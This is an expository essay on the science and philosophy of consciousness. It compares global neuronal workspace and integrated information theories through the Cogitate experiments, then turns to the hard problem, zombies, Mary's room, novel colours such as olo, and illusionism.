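The philosopher Tim Bayne notes in Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?* that in 2022 he and a colleague listed 22 theories about what the correlate should be, and that someone with broader criteria later counted more than 200. Two of the best known make opposite predictions about where and when to look for the correlate.

Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) grew out of work by the psychologist Bernard Baars, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene developed into a theory about neurons. On this theory, many specialised systems in the brain work at the same time without the person being conscious of what they are doing. According to *Consciousness in the Brain*, information enters a workspace of long-range connections between the frontal, parietal and cingulate areas when attention amplifies it enough. The person can then talk about it, act on it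 or use it to make a decision. The theory holds that being conscious of something is having it broadcast through this workspace.

Dehaene thinks information enters the workspace suddenly, in what he calls ignition. When people watch a rapid stream of items and look for two targets, they often miss the second. They tend either to see it or to miss it completely, with little in between, and Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, count this among the best evidence for the theory.

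Several predictions follow. If a woman sees a face pointing left, her workspace has to contain that information, so researchers should be able to decode it from her prefrontal cortex. The workspace has to update whenever her experience changes, so there should be a burst of activity 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the face appears and another after it vanishes. Between the bursts, the neurons could store the information without firing much. During the first burst, the prefrontal cortex should briefly synchronise with the areas that recognise faces.

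Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) starts from experience and works back to the brain. Someone who sees a blue book has one experience of a blue book, not separate experiences of blue and a colourless book. Tononi infers that whatever produces the experience must also be unified, with parts that affect one another so much that it cannot be understood as a collection of independent parts. He calls his measure of this unity integrated information, or Φ (phi).

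Two switches are enough to show the idea behind an early version of the measure. Suppose that at every tick of a clock, each switch copies the other's last setting. Anyone who knows both present settings can work out which of the four possible combinations came before, which is 2 bits of information. If we cut the connections and look at each switch alone, its present setting shows nothing about its own last setting, so the parts carry 0 bits:

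Φ = 2 − 0 = 2

Now suppose that each switch copies only itself. The pair still carries 2 bits about its past, but the separate switches carry 1 bit each, so nothing is lost by cutting them apart:

Φ = 2 − (1 + 1) = 0

Calculating Φ for a larger system requires comparing the possible ways of cutting it and using the cut that makes the least difference. Even the worm's 302 neurons can be split into two groups in about 4 × 10⁹⁰ ways, so nobody can calculate Φ for a human brain. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* that critics often raise this problem.

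Tononi and his colleagues therefore rely on anatomy. Sensory areas towards the back of the cortex have dense, grid-like connections, which should make Φ high, whereas much of the prefrontal cortex seems to consist of more separate columns. They expect to find consciousness mainly at the back. On their theory, an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects in the brain, so the activity at the back should last as long as the experience does. Seeing the outline of a face and recognising it as a face are parts of one experience, so the areas responsible for each should stay synchronised throughout.

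### What 256 people looked at

In 2018 Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts began a project called Cogitate, in which leading proponents of global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory (IIT) agreed in advance on experiments that could count against their theories. In February 2023, four months before announcing the results, Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. They intended to keep proponents of the two theories out of data collection and analysis, but did not fully succeed. The project's web page, ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, lists Melanie Boly both as a proponent of IIT and as head of one of the sites that recorded from patients.

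Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published the full results in *Nature* under the same title. The team tested 256 people, 120 with fMRI, 102 with MEG and 34 with electrodes inside their skulls. For fMRI and MEG, they used a third of the usable data to develop their analysis and then ran it on the rest.

The participants looked at 20 each of faces, objects, letters and meaningless shapes that resembled letters. The pictures faced left, right or forwards, and each stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants had to respond when they saw either of two targets, which were a particular face and object in some blocks and a particular letter and letter-like shape in others. They could ignore the two categories that didn't contain a target. This let the team study people who saw a face clearly but had no reason to respond to it. In a separate experiment, a surprise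 memory test confirmed that people had been conscious of the pictures they could ignore.

To find out where the brain held information about the pictures, the team trained programs to decode it from activity at the back of the cortex and from the prefrontal cortex:

| What the program had to work out | Method | Guessing | Back | Prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face or object | Electrodes | 50% | over 95% | about 70% |
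| Face or object | fMRI | 50% | about 75% | about 60% |
| Which way a face was pointing | Electrodes | 33% | about 95% | no better than guessing |
| Which way a face was pointing | MEG | 33% | about 75% | 35% |
| Which way a face was pointing | fMRI | 33% | about 45% | no better than guessing |

Under the rules agreed beforehand, a theory had to pass on both category and direction. IIT passed both easily. GNWT had only the 35% from MEG, and that may have been a signal leaking from the back of the brain. Adding prefrontal activity to activity from the back did not improve the decoding. Both theories allow this, since a workspace that only broadcasts information would not add any. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein pointed out that decoding information from the brain does not show that the brain uses it, and this applies to these results too. IIT's supporters had declined to treat this test as critical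 because their theory concerns the information a system has for itself, not what an outsider can extract from it.

The timing results came mostly from the electrodes. At the back of the brain, 25 of 657 electrodes recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture, as IIT predicts, and at 13 of these the activity also differed between categories of picture. This was enough for IIT's prediction to pass, though most electrodes there did not show the predicted pattern. Of the 53 electrodes that responded most to faces, only 8 recorded activity that lasted. Information about whether the picture was a face also lasted, but information about which way the face was pointing faded after half a second, even when the face was still visible.

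The worst result for global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) came from the prefrontal cortex, where the theory predicted one burst of activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. Of 655 electrodes there, 123 recorded a response when the picture appeared, but none recorded both bursts. The analysis could have detected this pattern, because it did so at 10 electrodes in visual areas.

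IIT did worst on the test of which areas synchronise. Its supporters had predicted steady, high-frequency synchrony between the earliest visual areas and those that recognise faces or objects, but the team found only brief synchrony at low frequencies. The agreed measure also failed to detect the link with the prefrontal cortex that GNWT predicted. A different measure detected this link in the electrode recordings, at about the right time, but the team had not chosen it as the official test.

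### Why neither theory died

Neither side had to give up its theory, partly because the experiment did not test what makes each theory distinctive. No one knows how to measure Φ in a person's brain or check directly whether something is in a workspace. Ferrante and colleagues could instead test each side's prediction about where its proposed process would happen. In Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth calls this limitation a pity, but necessary to make the theories comparable.

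The prediction about the prefrontal cortex, for example, follows from the claims that consciousness is broadcasting and that the prefrontal cortex has a central role in it. If the prediction fails, at least one of these claims is false, but the experiment does not show which. Seth mentions the Duhem–Quine thesis, the idea that nearly all scientific tests have this limitation. In astronomy, the mistake has sometimes been in the theory and sometimes in another assumption. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory, supposed that there was another planet, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed, they again supposed that there was another planet, but there was none, and Newton's theory was wrong.

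IIT's proponents attributed the missing synchrony to having only 12 electrodes in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, which is a reasonable explanation. They also suggested that they might have predicted the wrong frequency. They concluded that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness and that neither the prefrontal cortex nor broadcasting is necessary. The results don't justify this conclusion, because every participant had a working prefrontal cortex that responded to the pictures, and decoding from the back of the cortex can't show what people would experience without the front.

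On the other side, supporters of GNWT now deny that the missing second burst is a problem. Gibbons and colleagues, who include proponents of both theories, write that such a burst is "not a direct prediction" because it should occur only if the person is aware of the picture vanishing. But the participants were staring at a face on an otherwise empty screen, so it is hard to believe that they did not notice it vanish. The Cogitate team call its disappearance a clear change in what people were conscious of. Researchers could test the GNWT supporters' explanation by asking people to watch for the moment the picture vanishes.

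The same paper changes another of GNWT's predictions. In Cogitate, the workspace was supposed to store information silently between the two bursts. The new prediction is "active and sustained maintenance" for as long as the person is conscious of the picture, which is much closer to IIT's prediction about timing. Researchers should revise a theory when its predictions fail, but this revision makes it harder to say which results of the first experiment would have counted against GNWT.

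### A letter about pseudoscience

The Cogitate team first announced its results in June 2023, and some press reports presented IIT as a leading theory that had done well. That September, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They objected that the experiments had not tested IIT's central claims, and that those claims have strange consequences. In 2014, for example, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had worked out that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a person without doing anything people would call intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious.

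Many researchers who disliked IIT also disliked the letter. Chalmers compared the letter to dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute. In 2025, some of the signatories argued at more length, in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, that IIT's core claims cannot be tested even in principle. Tononi and his colleagues replied that their critics assumed consciousness is a matter of what a system does. Seth and Àlex Gómez-Marín thought the charge of pseudoscience was unwarranted but also found fault with the defence.

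The complaint about testing has some merit, but it does not apply only to IIT. *Falsification and consciousness* (Kleiner and Hoel, 2021) points out that testing any theory of consciousness means comparing the experience it predicts with the experience researchers infer from what someone says or does. Suppose two machines answer every question identically, but one has many internal feedback loops and the other has none. IIT implies that only the first could be conscious. If researchers trust both machines' answers equally, they have already refuted IIT, and if they don't trust the answers, they can't test it on these machines. A theory that made consciousness depend entirely on what a system reports would avoid this problem, but no report could ever count against it.

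A supporter of integrated information theory can answer that we should trust reports from people, whose brains are much alike, but not from machines built in a completely different way. This is sensible, and researchers already work this way. But it is a linking premise, and it restricts the tests to creatures similar to those whose reports we already trust.

### Switching off the front of a mouse's brain

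Cogitate only recorded brain activity, so it could not establish whether the prefrontal cortex is needed for consciousness. Gibbons and colleagues plan to record from individual neurons in macaques and mice while the animals see pictures or hear sounds, only some of which they have to respond to. On some trials, the researchers will also use light to silence part of the prefrontal cortex in the mice, and an electric current to disturb it in the macaques.

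If GNWT is right, this should change what can be decoded from the parietal cortex, a part of the workspace further back in the brain. If IIT is right, information about the picture should survive in the parietal or sensory areas. The researchers will continue until the evidence favours one answer by at least ten to one. They published the plan in February 2026.

This is a better test of whether the back of the brain depends on the front, but it won't show whether the animals are conscious of the pictures. The researchers assume that they are, because the pictures are large, clear and shown on their own. Suppose the researchers silence the front and can still decode the picture from the back. An IIT supporter would say that the mouse still sees it, while a GNWT supporter could say that the information is there but the mouse is no longer aware of it, as with the monkeys' neurons that tracked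 unseen pictures. Because the mouse can't say what it sees, someone would have to do the experiment on people, but a person whose prefrontal cortex had been disrupted might see the picture and be unable to say so.

### Explanations of the impasse

Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige think the problem is what researchers choose to measure. GNWT predicts that consciousness involves the prefrontal cortex, but so do some higher-order theories, which hold that a mental state becomes conscious when the brain represents it to itself. IIT and recurrent processing theory also share a prediction about the back of the cortex. An experiment like Cogitate therefore counts for or against several theories at once.

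They also looked for things that researchers seldom measure. In their sample of 57 experiments on the contents of consciousness, from 30 publications, none clearly involved a pleasant or unpleasant experience, and only six did by the most generous count. This omission is striking because so much of life consists of such experiences. But they say that measuring something new would not help alone, because most of the theories imply nothing about it. A result can only decide between two theories if they predict different things. This is a fair explanation of why Cogitate did not pick a winner from among 22 or 200 theories, but GNWT and IIT did make different predictions, and neither was ruled out.

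In *Have Grand Theories of Consciousness Earned Their Keep?*, published in *Neuron* in October 2026, Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen blame the theories. According to *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, 2026), they argue that such theories are often "too vague, too flexible, or too metaphysical to fail decisively". They say that supporters explain away negative findings as problems of implementation and that the theories' predictions "quietly evolve". GNWT's revised predictions are a good example. But explaining away a finding can be right, as it was when Newton's supporters explained away the path of Uranus. The explanation should lead to a new prediction that could fail, and the experiments on macaques and mice will at least provide some predictions of that kind.

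In The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, who both worked on Cogitate, question the assumption, shared by almost everybody, that waking life is a continuous stream of experience. They suggest it may be more like ragtime, with its uneven rhythms. The idea has a long history. The Brains Blog's *Is Consciousness a “Stream”?* contrasts William James, who thought people experience even gaps and changes as continuous, with the Buddhist philosophers of the Abhidharma, who thought a trained observer would notice separate moments. *Where is my mind* (2025) reviews research on mind blanking, in which people who are awake report that nothing was in their mind.

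If Fallon and Pitts are right, Cogitate's results on timing need to be re-examined. Both camps assumed that someone who looks at a face for 1.5 seconds is conscious of it the whole time. If people are conscious of it for only part of that time, activity at the back of the brain that fades early is no longer a problem for IIT, and GNWT does not have to explain what happens in the workspace between one burst and the next. This is hard to test, because people who report a gap may have had an experience and forgotten it, and asking them whether they are still conscious of the face will make them attend to it.

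Consciousness may also have no single neural correlate. *Towards a pluralistic neurobiological understanding of consciousness* argues that even within vision, the location and timing of the brain activity that accompanies awareness depend on what people are looking at and on their own state. If so, some of the conflicting results could all be correct, and consciousness would turn out to be several things, as memory did.

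### A patient who imagined playing tennis

Goodale and Owen's best evidence that researchers can do without a grand theory is Owen's own work. In 2006 he and his colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman who had been unresponsive for five months after an accident, according to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society. Doctors had diagnosed a vegetative state, meaning that she was awake at times but showed no sign of awareness. The team asked her to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking through her house. Imagining tennis activated an area involved in planning movements, and imagining the walk activated areas involved in navigation, just as in healthy volunteers.

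Some critics suggested that the word "tennis" could have triggered the patient's brain activity automatically, but the activity lasted for about 30 seconds, until the team told her to rest. In 2010 Martin Monti, Owen and colleagues asked another patient six yes-or-no questions about his life, and told him to imagine playing tennis for one answer and walking around for the other. His brain activity matched the correct answer to five questions and indicated no answer to the sixth. This is very hard to explain unless he understood the questions.

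In 2024 Yelena Bodien and colleagues reported that, of 241 patients who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 followed commands when tested in a scanner or with EEG. Kazazian and Owen write in *Consciousness science at a crossroads* (2025) that such discoveries challenge long-standing assumptions about these patients. These discoveries can change what doctors tell families and how they decide whether to withdraw treatment.

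The test can detect consciousness but can't rule it out. Bodien's team also examined 112 patients who could visibly follow commands, and only 43 passed the test in the scanner or with EEG. Someone may fail because they are deaf, asleep, unable to understand the language or too tired to concentrate for half a minute, and they may still be in pain.

For those patients, doctors would like a measure that requires no cooperation. One is the perturbational complexity index, which Boly (2026), in *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand*, describes as moving towards clinical use. Researchers send a magnetic pulse through the skull, record the EEG response, and check how far a computer can compress the recording. In someone who is awake, the response spreads through the brain in a complicated pattern that does not compress well. In dreamless sleep or under many anaesthetics, the response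 is simpler or stays in one place.

This index counts somewhat against Goodale and Owen's view, because its developers took the idea from IIT. But its success does not confirm IIT, because a workspace would probably also need a brain in which signals spread widely and in varied ways, and a doctor can use the index without believing either theory.

The index also depends on reports, as Owen's method does. Researchers calibrated it by testing people who could say afterwards whether they had experienced anything. *Physically Sufficient Neural Mechanisms of Consciousness* asks how we can know whether a correlate found in healthy people still indicates consciousness in a badly damaged brain. Some patients recover and remember being conscious while they seemed unresponsive, which is some evidence that it does. A patient who recovers and remembers nothing may have been unconscious, or may have been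 conscious but formed no lasting memories, like H.M. after his operation.

### What a winner would settle

If one of the two theories eventually passed every test anyone could devise, it would answer many questions about ordinary human brains, such as whether a patient under anaesthetic is conscious. It would also give researchers a reason to count either one conscious subject or two in a split-brain patient.

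The less something resembles a healthy adult human, the less the winning theory would help us tell whether it is conscious. Gibbons and colleagues mention a fetus, a lobster and a large language model among the cases people want to decide. GNWT describes what a workspace does, so it seems to imply that anything with a workspace is conscious, whatever it is made of. According to IIT, a computer could simulate a human brain perfectly and have hardly any experience, because experience depends on how the computer's own parts affect one another. But the evidence for whichever theory won would come almost entirely from people and similar animals. If GNWT won, its supporters would still need to show that human consciousness depends on broadcasting itself, rather than on broadcasting by living neurons. Putnam and his critics had the same disagreement about pain in octopuses.

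Even if all of a theory's predictions were correct, that would not settle whether experience is identical to broadcasting or to a structure of causes, as Smart might say, or only accompanies it, as a dualist would say. Chalmers won his bet that nobody would find the neural correlate of consciousness by 2023, but he has always thought it possible that somebody will.

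## The hard problem: why brain activity is accompanied by experience

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1995) asked why any physical process should come with experience at all. He named this the hard problem, and it is the best-known reason for doubting that neuroscience can answer every question about the mind. Koch would have won his bet with Chalmers if he had found the neural correlate of consciousness in time, but that discovery would not have explained why the brain activity comes with experience.

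### What is left over

By experience Chalmers means the felt side of mental life, such as the redness of red, the sound of a clarinet or the smell of mothballs. Philosophers also call this phenomenal consciousness, and they call the felt qualities qualia. He contrasts the hard problem with "easy" ones, such as how the brain directs attention, combines information, controls behaviour and reports on its own states. He thinks these may take another century or two. His argument runs as follows:

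1. To explain an ability such as attention, it is enough to find the mechanism that performs it.
2. After someone has explained every such ability, it still makes sense to ask why using them comes with experience.
3. An account of the brain's mechanisms therefore does not, by itself, explain experience.

Chalmers supports the second step by comparing experience with genes. A gene is whatever stores and passes on hereditary information, so anyone who accepts that DNA does this but complains that nobody has explained why it is a gene has misunderstood the word. But a person can accept a complete account of how the brain tells red from green and still ask why seeing red feels like anything, without misunderstanding the word "experience".

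Chalmers applies the argument to two theories. Crick and Koch had suggested that consciousness depends on neurons firing in step, 35 to 75 times a second, which might also be how the brain binds an object's colour to its shape. Chalmers says that this could explain binding, but not why it is accompanied by any feeling. Baars's workspace theory could explain how information becomes available for speech and decisions, but that leaves open why having it available should feel like anything. The same question would have remained even if the Cogitate experiments had clearly favoured one of the theories they tested.

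The obvious reply is that nobody knows what a finished neuroscience will contain. Chalmers answers that it will contain more facts about how physical things are arranged and how they change, and that such facts can only explain other facts of the same kind. Most of the later dispute is about whether he is right.

### Bats, pain and zombies

Chalmers was building on older arguments. In *What is it like to be a bat?*, Nagel (1974) said that consciousness makes the mind–body problem different from ordinary problems of reduction, such as explaining water as H₂O. Bats find insects by calling and listening for the echoes. There is presumably something it is like for a bat to do this, but a person could study its brain for years without finding out what it is like.

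Nagel argued that every experience belongs to a particular point of view, while science makes progress by leaving particular points of view behind. A creature without eyes could understand lightning as well as we do. But if we leave behind the bat's point of view, we lose the experience we were trying to understand. Nagel did not conclude that physicalism is false. He thought we don't understand how it could be true, just as an ancient Greek who was told that matter is energy would not have understood how that could be true.

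Love (2026) goes further in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, arguing that looking for a science of experience is a category error, like looking for a science of the meaning of life, because science deals only with what any observer could check. He accepts research on neural correlates and anaesthesia. But his premise is about how people find out about experience, which does not settle what could explain it. A dentist may know why I have a toothache even though only I can feel it.

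Saul Kripke argued in the early 1970s that pain cannot be the firing of C-fibres or any other brain process. Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, reduces Kripke's argument to two claims. The first is that an identity of this kind, if true, is necessarily true. The Morning Star is the Evening Star, and since nothing can fail to be itself, they could not have been two things. The second is that we can conceive of pain without C-fibre firing, from which Kripke concludes that the two are not identical.

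Kripke argued that when we seem to conceive of heat without molecular motion, we are really imagining something else that causes the sensation of heat. This explanation doesn't work for pain, because anything that feels exactly like pain is pain. *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, by Joseph Levine, explains that the usual distinction between how a thing appears and how it is does not apply to conscious states.

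Levine kept Kripke's intuition but concluded more cautiously that pain might still be a brain process, although we would not understand why that process hurts. Chemists who know how H₂O molecules behave can see why water freezes and boils. But in a passage that Polger and Sufka quote, Levine says that C-fibre firing does not explain "why pain should feel the way it does". He called this the explanatory gap. According to Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, he has since become more doubtful that physicalism can close it.

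The most famous of these arguments is about zombies. DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, describe a zombie as a creature that nobody could tell from one of us, even with a brain scanner, but that experiences nothing. In the version that threatens physicalism, the zombie matches a real person down to the last particle:

1. Zombies are conceivable, meaning that no contradiction follows from the description of one.
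2. Whatever is conceivable in this sense is possible.
3. If zombies are possible, the physical facts do not fix all the facts.
4. Physicalism is therefore false.

Nobody in this debate thinks that zombies exist. Dennett denied that they are conceivable, saying that people who claim to imagine a zombie have not imagined it in enough detail. Other physicalists deny that whatever is conceivable is possible. For example, before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, a mathematician could imagine someone finding a counterexample, though none was possible. Chalmers replies that perfect reasoning would have exposed the contradiction in such a counterexample, and that he sees no reason to expect a contradiction in the idea of a zombie.

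In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, 16% thought zombies (beings physically identical to people but without experience) inconceivable, 37% thought them conceivable but impossible, and 24% thought them possible. Experiments can't settle which view is right, because a zombie would give the same results as a person.

### What Mary learns

In 1982 Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour vision from black-and-white books and screens. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical.

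The Norwegian vision scientist Knut Nordby came closest to being a real Mary. He was born without working cones, the cells in the eye that make colour vision possible. He wrote that his thorough knowledge of the physics and physiology of colour did not help him understand what colours are really like. But Nordby, like everyone else, didn't know every physical fact, so his experience can't confirm the story. Dennett thought that someone who did know every physical fact would recognise red at once, and would not be fooled if handed a blue banana.

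David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow said that Mary gains abilities, such as being able to imagine red, but learns no new fact. Their account seems incomplete, because on seeing the tomato Mary might think, "So this is what other people have been seeing all along", which sounds like a belief that could be true or false.

Paul Churchland replied to both Nagel and Jackson in *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States*. He argued that Mary has two ways of knowing about the same thing, by having learned a set of sentences and by having her own visual system in the right state. He also pointed out that Jackson's argument would work just as well against dualism. If Mary's books had described a non-physical soul in complete detail, she would still have learned something from the tomato. This objection doesn't explain what she learned. Jackson later gave up the argument and became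 a physicalist.

### Colours that nobody had seen

Anti-reductionists often complain that matches between colour experiences and neurons are mere correspondences that researchers noticed after the fact. In *Chimerical Colors*, Paul Churchland (2007) answered by using a theory of colour vision to predict experiences that people had almost certainly never had.

The theory starts from the eye's three types of cone, L, M and S, which respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths. Their signals feed into the three channels that Churchland used in his account of content. Havrilla (2013), in *Complementing Churchland's Novel Strategy*, gives the equations:

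red–green = 50 + (*L* − *M*)/2

yellow–blue = 50 + (*L* + *M*)/4 − *S*/2

white–black = 50 + (*L* + *M* + *S*)/6 − *B*/2

Here *L*, *M* and *S* are the activity of the cones and *B* is the brightness of the surroundings, all from 0 to 100. Each channel also runs from 0 to 100, the first from green to red, the second from blue to yellow and the third from black to white. A value of 50 is neutral.

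The white–black channel can reach 0 only if all three cones are inactive and the surroundings are as bright as possible. The other two channels are then at exactly 50, so the person sees no hue, and in normal conditions nothing can look both completely black and blue. But prolonged stimulation fatigues a channel. If someone stares at a yellow patch until their yellow–blue channel is 40 points low and then looks at something black, the channels will be at 50, 10 and 0 instead of the usual 50, 50 and 0. This corresponds to a strong blue that is as dark as black. The theory also predicts that someone who stares at blue-green and then looks at orange will see a more intense orange than any surface could have. Churchland printed coloured plates so that his readers could try this.

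Macpherson is more cautious about these colours in *Novel Colour Experiences and Their Implications*. After staring at red, people see an after-image that is closer to blue-green than to the green the theory predicts. Physiologists have found neurons with opposed responses to colour, but not along the theory's axes. The theory also implies that nobody can see a reddish green. But in 1983, Hewitt Crane and Thomas Piantanida held the border between a red stripe and a green one still on people's retinas, and some people reported a new hue there, while others saw only a mixture of red and green dots or patches. Macpherson concludes that establishing whether Churchland's colours exist will take more experiments.

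There is better evidence for a new colour called olo. In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) tried to stimulate M cones alone. Ordinary light can't do this, because any wavelength that affects M cones also affects at least one of the other types. The team mapped between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in the retinas of five people and identified each one's type. They then tracked the eye's tiny movements with infrared light while aiming about 100,000 laser pulses a second at the M cones. The participants saw a coloured square not quite twice as wide as the full Moon.

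The participants described olo as blue-green or teal, and more intense than any colour they had seen. Their colour matches support this, since all of them had to dilute olo with white before it matched the purest natural light of a similar hue. They rated olo's saturation 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for the natural light. When the team deliberately aimed the pulses two cones off target, the participants saw the laser's ordinary colour instead of olo.

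The team estimates that neighbouring cones captured two thirds of the light, so nobody has yet seen what M cones produce alone. Three of the five participants were co-authors, though they did not know which condition they were in.

These experiments answer the complaint about mere correspondences. The Berkeley team predicted from physiology that there should be a colour outside the normal range, and knew how to produce it. Havrilla recommends treating Churchland's colours as interventions, and olo could be treated the same way, since changing the activity in the visual system changes the experience. But a dualist who thinks that brain activity causes experience expects this too. Chalmers looks forward to finding laws that connect brain activity with experience, and good laws would predict new colours.

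Physiology was less helpful in predicting what olo would look like. Ren Ng, who led the work, said in PsyPost's *Scientists create a new color never before seen by human eyes* that he had expected the "greenest green you never saw" and was surprised by the blue. The equations' prediction is even further off. If *M* is 100 and the other cones are inactive, the red–green channel is at 0 and the yellow–blue channel is at 75, which should be a yellowish green. Participants called the olo background green or blue-green even when the team used a laser that hardly affects S cones. This is evidence against these simple equations, but not against the idea that colour experiences are brain states, since more accurate equations might predict olo's appearance correctly.

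Even perfect equations would only specify how olo compares with other colours. Someone who has seen teal can learn a lot from hearing that olo is like a more intense teal, but Mary, in her black-and-white room, would learn much less. Macpherson points out that physiology explains the structure of colour experience, such as why orange is between red and yellow, but that a completely different set of qualities with the same structure would fit the physiology equally well. In *Modeling, Localization and the Explanation of Phenomenal Properties*, Horst (2005) uses case studies to argue similarly that vision research explains some facts about experience without closing the explanatory gap.

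### The comparison with vitalism

Patricia Churchland thinks Chalmers's question only looks special because we know so little. In "The Hornswoggle Problem" (1996), she argued that nobody can know in advance which problems are the hard ones. Neuroscientists could not fully explain attention or short-term memory either. She also gave little weight to our inability to imagine how neurons could produce experience, since many people once couldn't imagine how lifeless molecules could make a living thing, and believed in a vital spirit.

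*What is Neurophilosophy and How Did Neurophilosophy Get Started?* argues that Chalmers and Nagel offer only reservations. It contrasts the two philosophers with Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who doubted that anxiety and poor diet were the main causes of gastritis and showed experimentally that a bacterium was responsible.

Chalmers distinguished the hard problem from vitalism in 1995. Vitalists doubted that a physical mechanism could reproduce, grow or heal itself, and their doubts went away when biologists found mechanisms that did. Chalmers does not doubt that neurons can do everything the brain does. He also says that people proposed vital spirit, like phlogiston, only to explain other things, whereas experience is itself what needs explaining. Dennett replied with a parody in which a vitalist accepts that biologists can explain growth, reproduction and self-repair but complains that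 they have left out life itself.

The parody shows that a question can seem unanswered after every explanation and still be confused. But it works because biologists can explain the vitalist's mistake, which is to think there is more to being alive than doing things like growing and reproducing. The same reply to Chalmers would require showing that there is nothing more to being in pain than what pain does, and Churchland's historical examples don't show this. They are a better objection to the zombie argument, which relies directly on what people can conceive. Her complaint about experiments also fails, because Chalmers is not proposing a rival account of attention or memory.

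Chalmers's *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* responds to 26 commentaries on his earlier paper about the hard problem, including one by Dennett. In the PhilPapers survey, 62% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that there is a hard problem, and 30% took the opposite view. The survey also found that 52% favoured physicalism about the mind and 32% rejected it. Many philosophers therefore seem to think both that there is a hard problem and that the mind is physical.

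### Does experience only seem to exist?

Illusionists say that phenomenal consciousness, as philosophers describe it, does not exist. Keith Frankish, who gave the view its current name in 2016, accepts that people see colours and suffer pain, but denies that these states have private, indescribable qualities beyond the functions they perform. On his view, introspection misrepresents brain states as having such qualities, so people who try to solve the hard problem are trying to explain something that doesn't exist.

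People can be wrong about their own experience. Most of us think we see colour right to the edges of our vision. In 2020 Michael Cohen and colleagues had people look around scenes in virtual reality while a computer gradually removed the colour from everything except the area they were looking at. Nearly a third failed to notice even when less than 5% of the display was still in colour.

Dennett, who defended a similar view for decades, thought we are also wrong to regard colours as simple qualities. In *A thought experiment*, he imagines Mr Clapgras, who wakes up to find all his emotional reactions to colours reversed, though he can still name and sort them as before. It is hard to say whether the colours look different to him, and Dennett takes this as a sign that colour experience is a complicated set of reactions. If he is right, the look of olo may consist only of its relations to other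 colours and how people respond to it, in which case Macpherson's leftover quality would not exist.

The best-known objection to illusionism is that an illusion is itself an experience. A traveller who sees a mirage is wrong about the water, but she still has the experience of seeming to see it. If it seems to me that I am in agony, the objection goes, then I am in agony. Frankish replies that "seems" need not refer to anything felt. It can mean that the brain represents something as being so and the person is inclined to judge that it is. Love finds this unconvincing and asks what people's reports of their experience would then be evidence of. An illusionist can answer that the reports are evidence of how the brain represents itself.

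This answer makes illusionism consistent, but not easy to believe, because accepting it means giving up something that seems more certain than any theory of the brain in exchange for a simpler account of the world. We would have more reason to accept it if illusionists could explain in detail how the brain produces the illusion.

### One thing under two descriptions

Other physicalists accept that experience is real and try to explain the gap away. David Papineau argues that pain is identical to a brain process, and that there is no further question about why the process comes with pain. Similarly, we can ask why people called Samuel Clemens "Mark Twain", but it makes no sense to ask why Samuel Clemens was Mark Twain. We discover such identities from evidence, and they need no further explanation.

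Papineau also explains why pain and brain activity still seem so different. When people think about a pain, they often bring back a faint version of it. They feel nothing like this when they think about neurons, so they conclude that the neurons leave out the pain. Papineau's answer is that they are thinking about the same thing in two ways. On this view, Mary gained a new way of thinking about a brain state she had already read about. Philosophers call such ways of thinking phenomenal concepts. Levine (2009), in *The Explanatory Gap*, describes this strategy for reconciling physicalism with the gap, and says it raises complex issues about what makes these concepts special.

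Chalmers argued in 1995 that identifying experiences with brain processes still leaves an explanatory gap. In his view, if nobody can derive the connection between them from physics, a theory of consciousness has to take that connection as basic, whether or not it is an identity.

In 2007 David Chalmers added a dilemma for those who explain the gap between brain activity and experience by some feature of our concepts. It depends on whether we can conceive of a zombie, a physical duplicate of a person with no experience, that lacks this feature. If we can, physics doesn't explain the feature either. If we can't, zombies have it too, and because they have no experience to know about, the feature doesn't explain what we know about ours. Papineau's defenders reply that the second half of the dilemma assumes people know something their zombie twins don't. They argue that if pain is a brain state,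 anyone in that state is in pain, so there could be no such twins.

The comparison with temperature helps show how much explanation Papineau has to give up. Physicists could derive the gas law from the identity between temperature and molecular energy. Someone who identifies pain with a brain process might be able to derive what pain does, such as making people pull their hands away. But nobody has any idea how to derive why the process hurts instead of tickling. Papineau accepts this because he thinks it is a mistake to demand such a derivation.

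Papineau also needs evidence for the identity. Whittenberger (2026), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness Is a Soluble One*, considers the correlations between mental states and brain states too strong for anyone to take non-physical views seriously. But Chalmers's laws would produce the same correlations. Papineau therefore has to rely, as Smart did, on the linking premise that we should prefer the simpler theory.

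### Beyond our understanding, or at the bottom of everything

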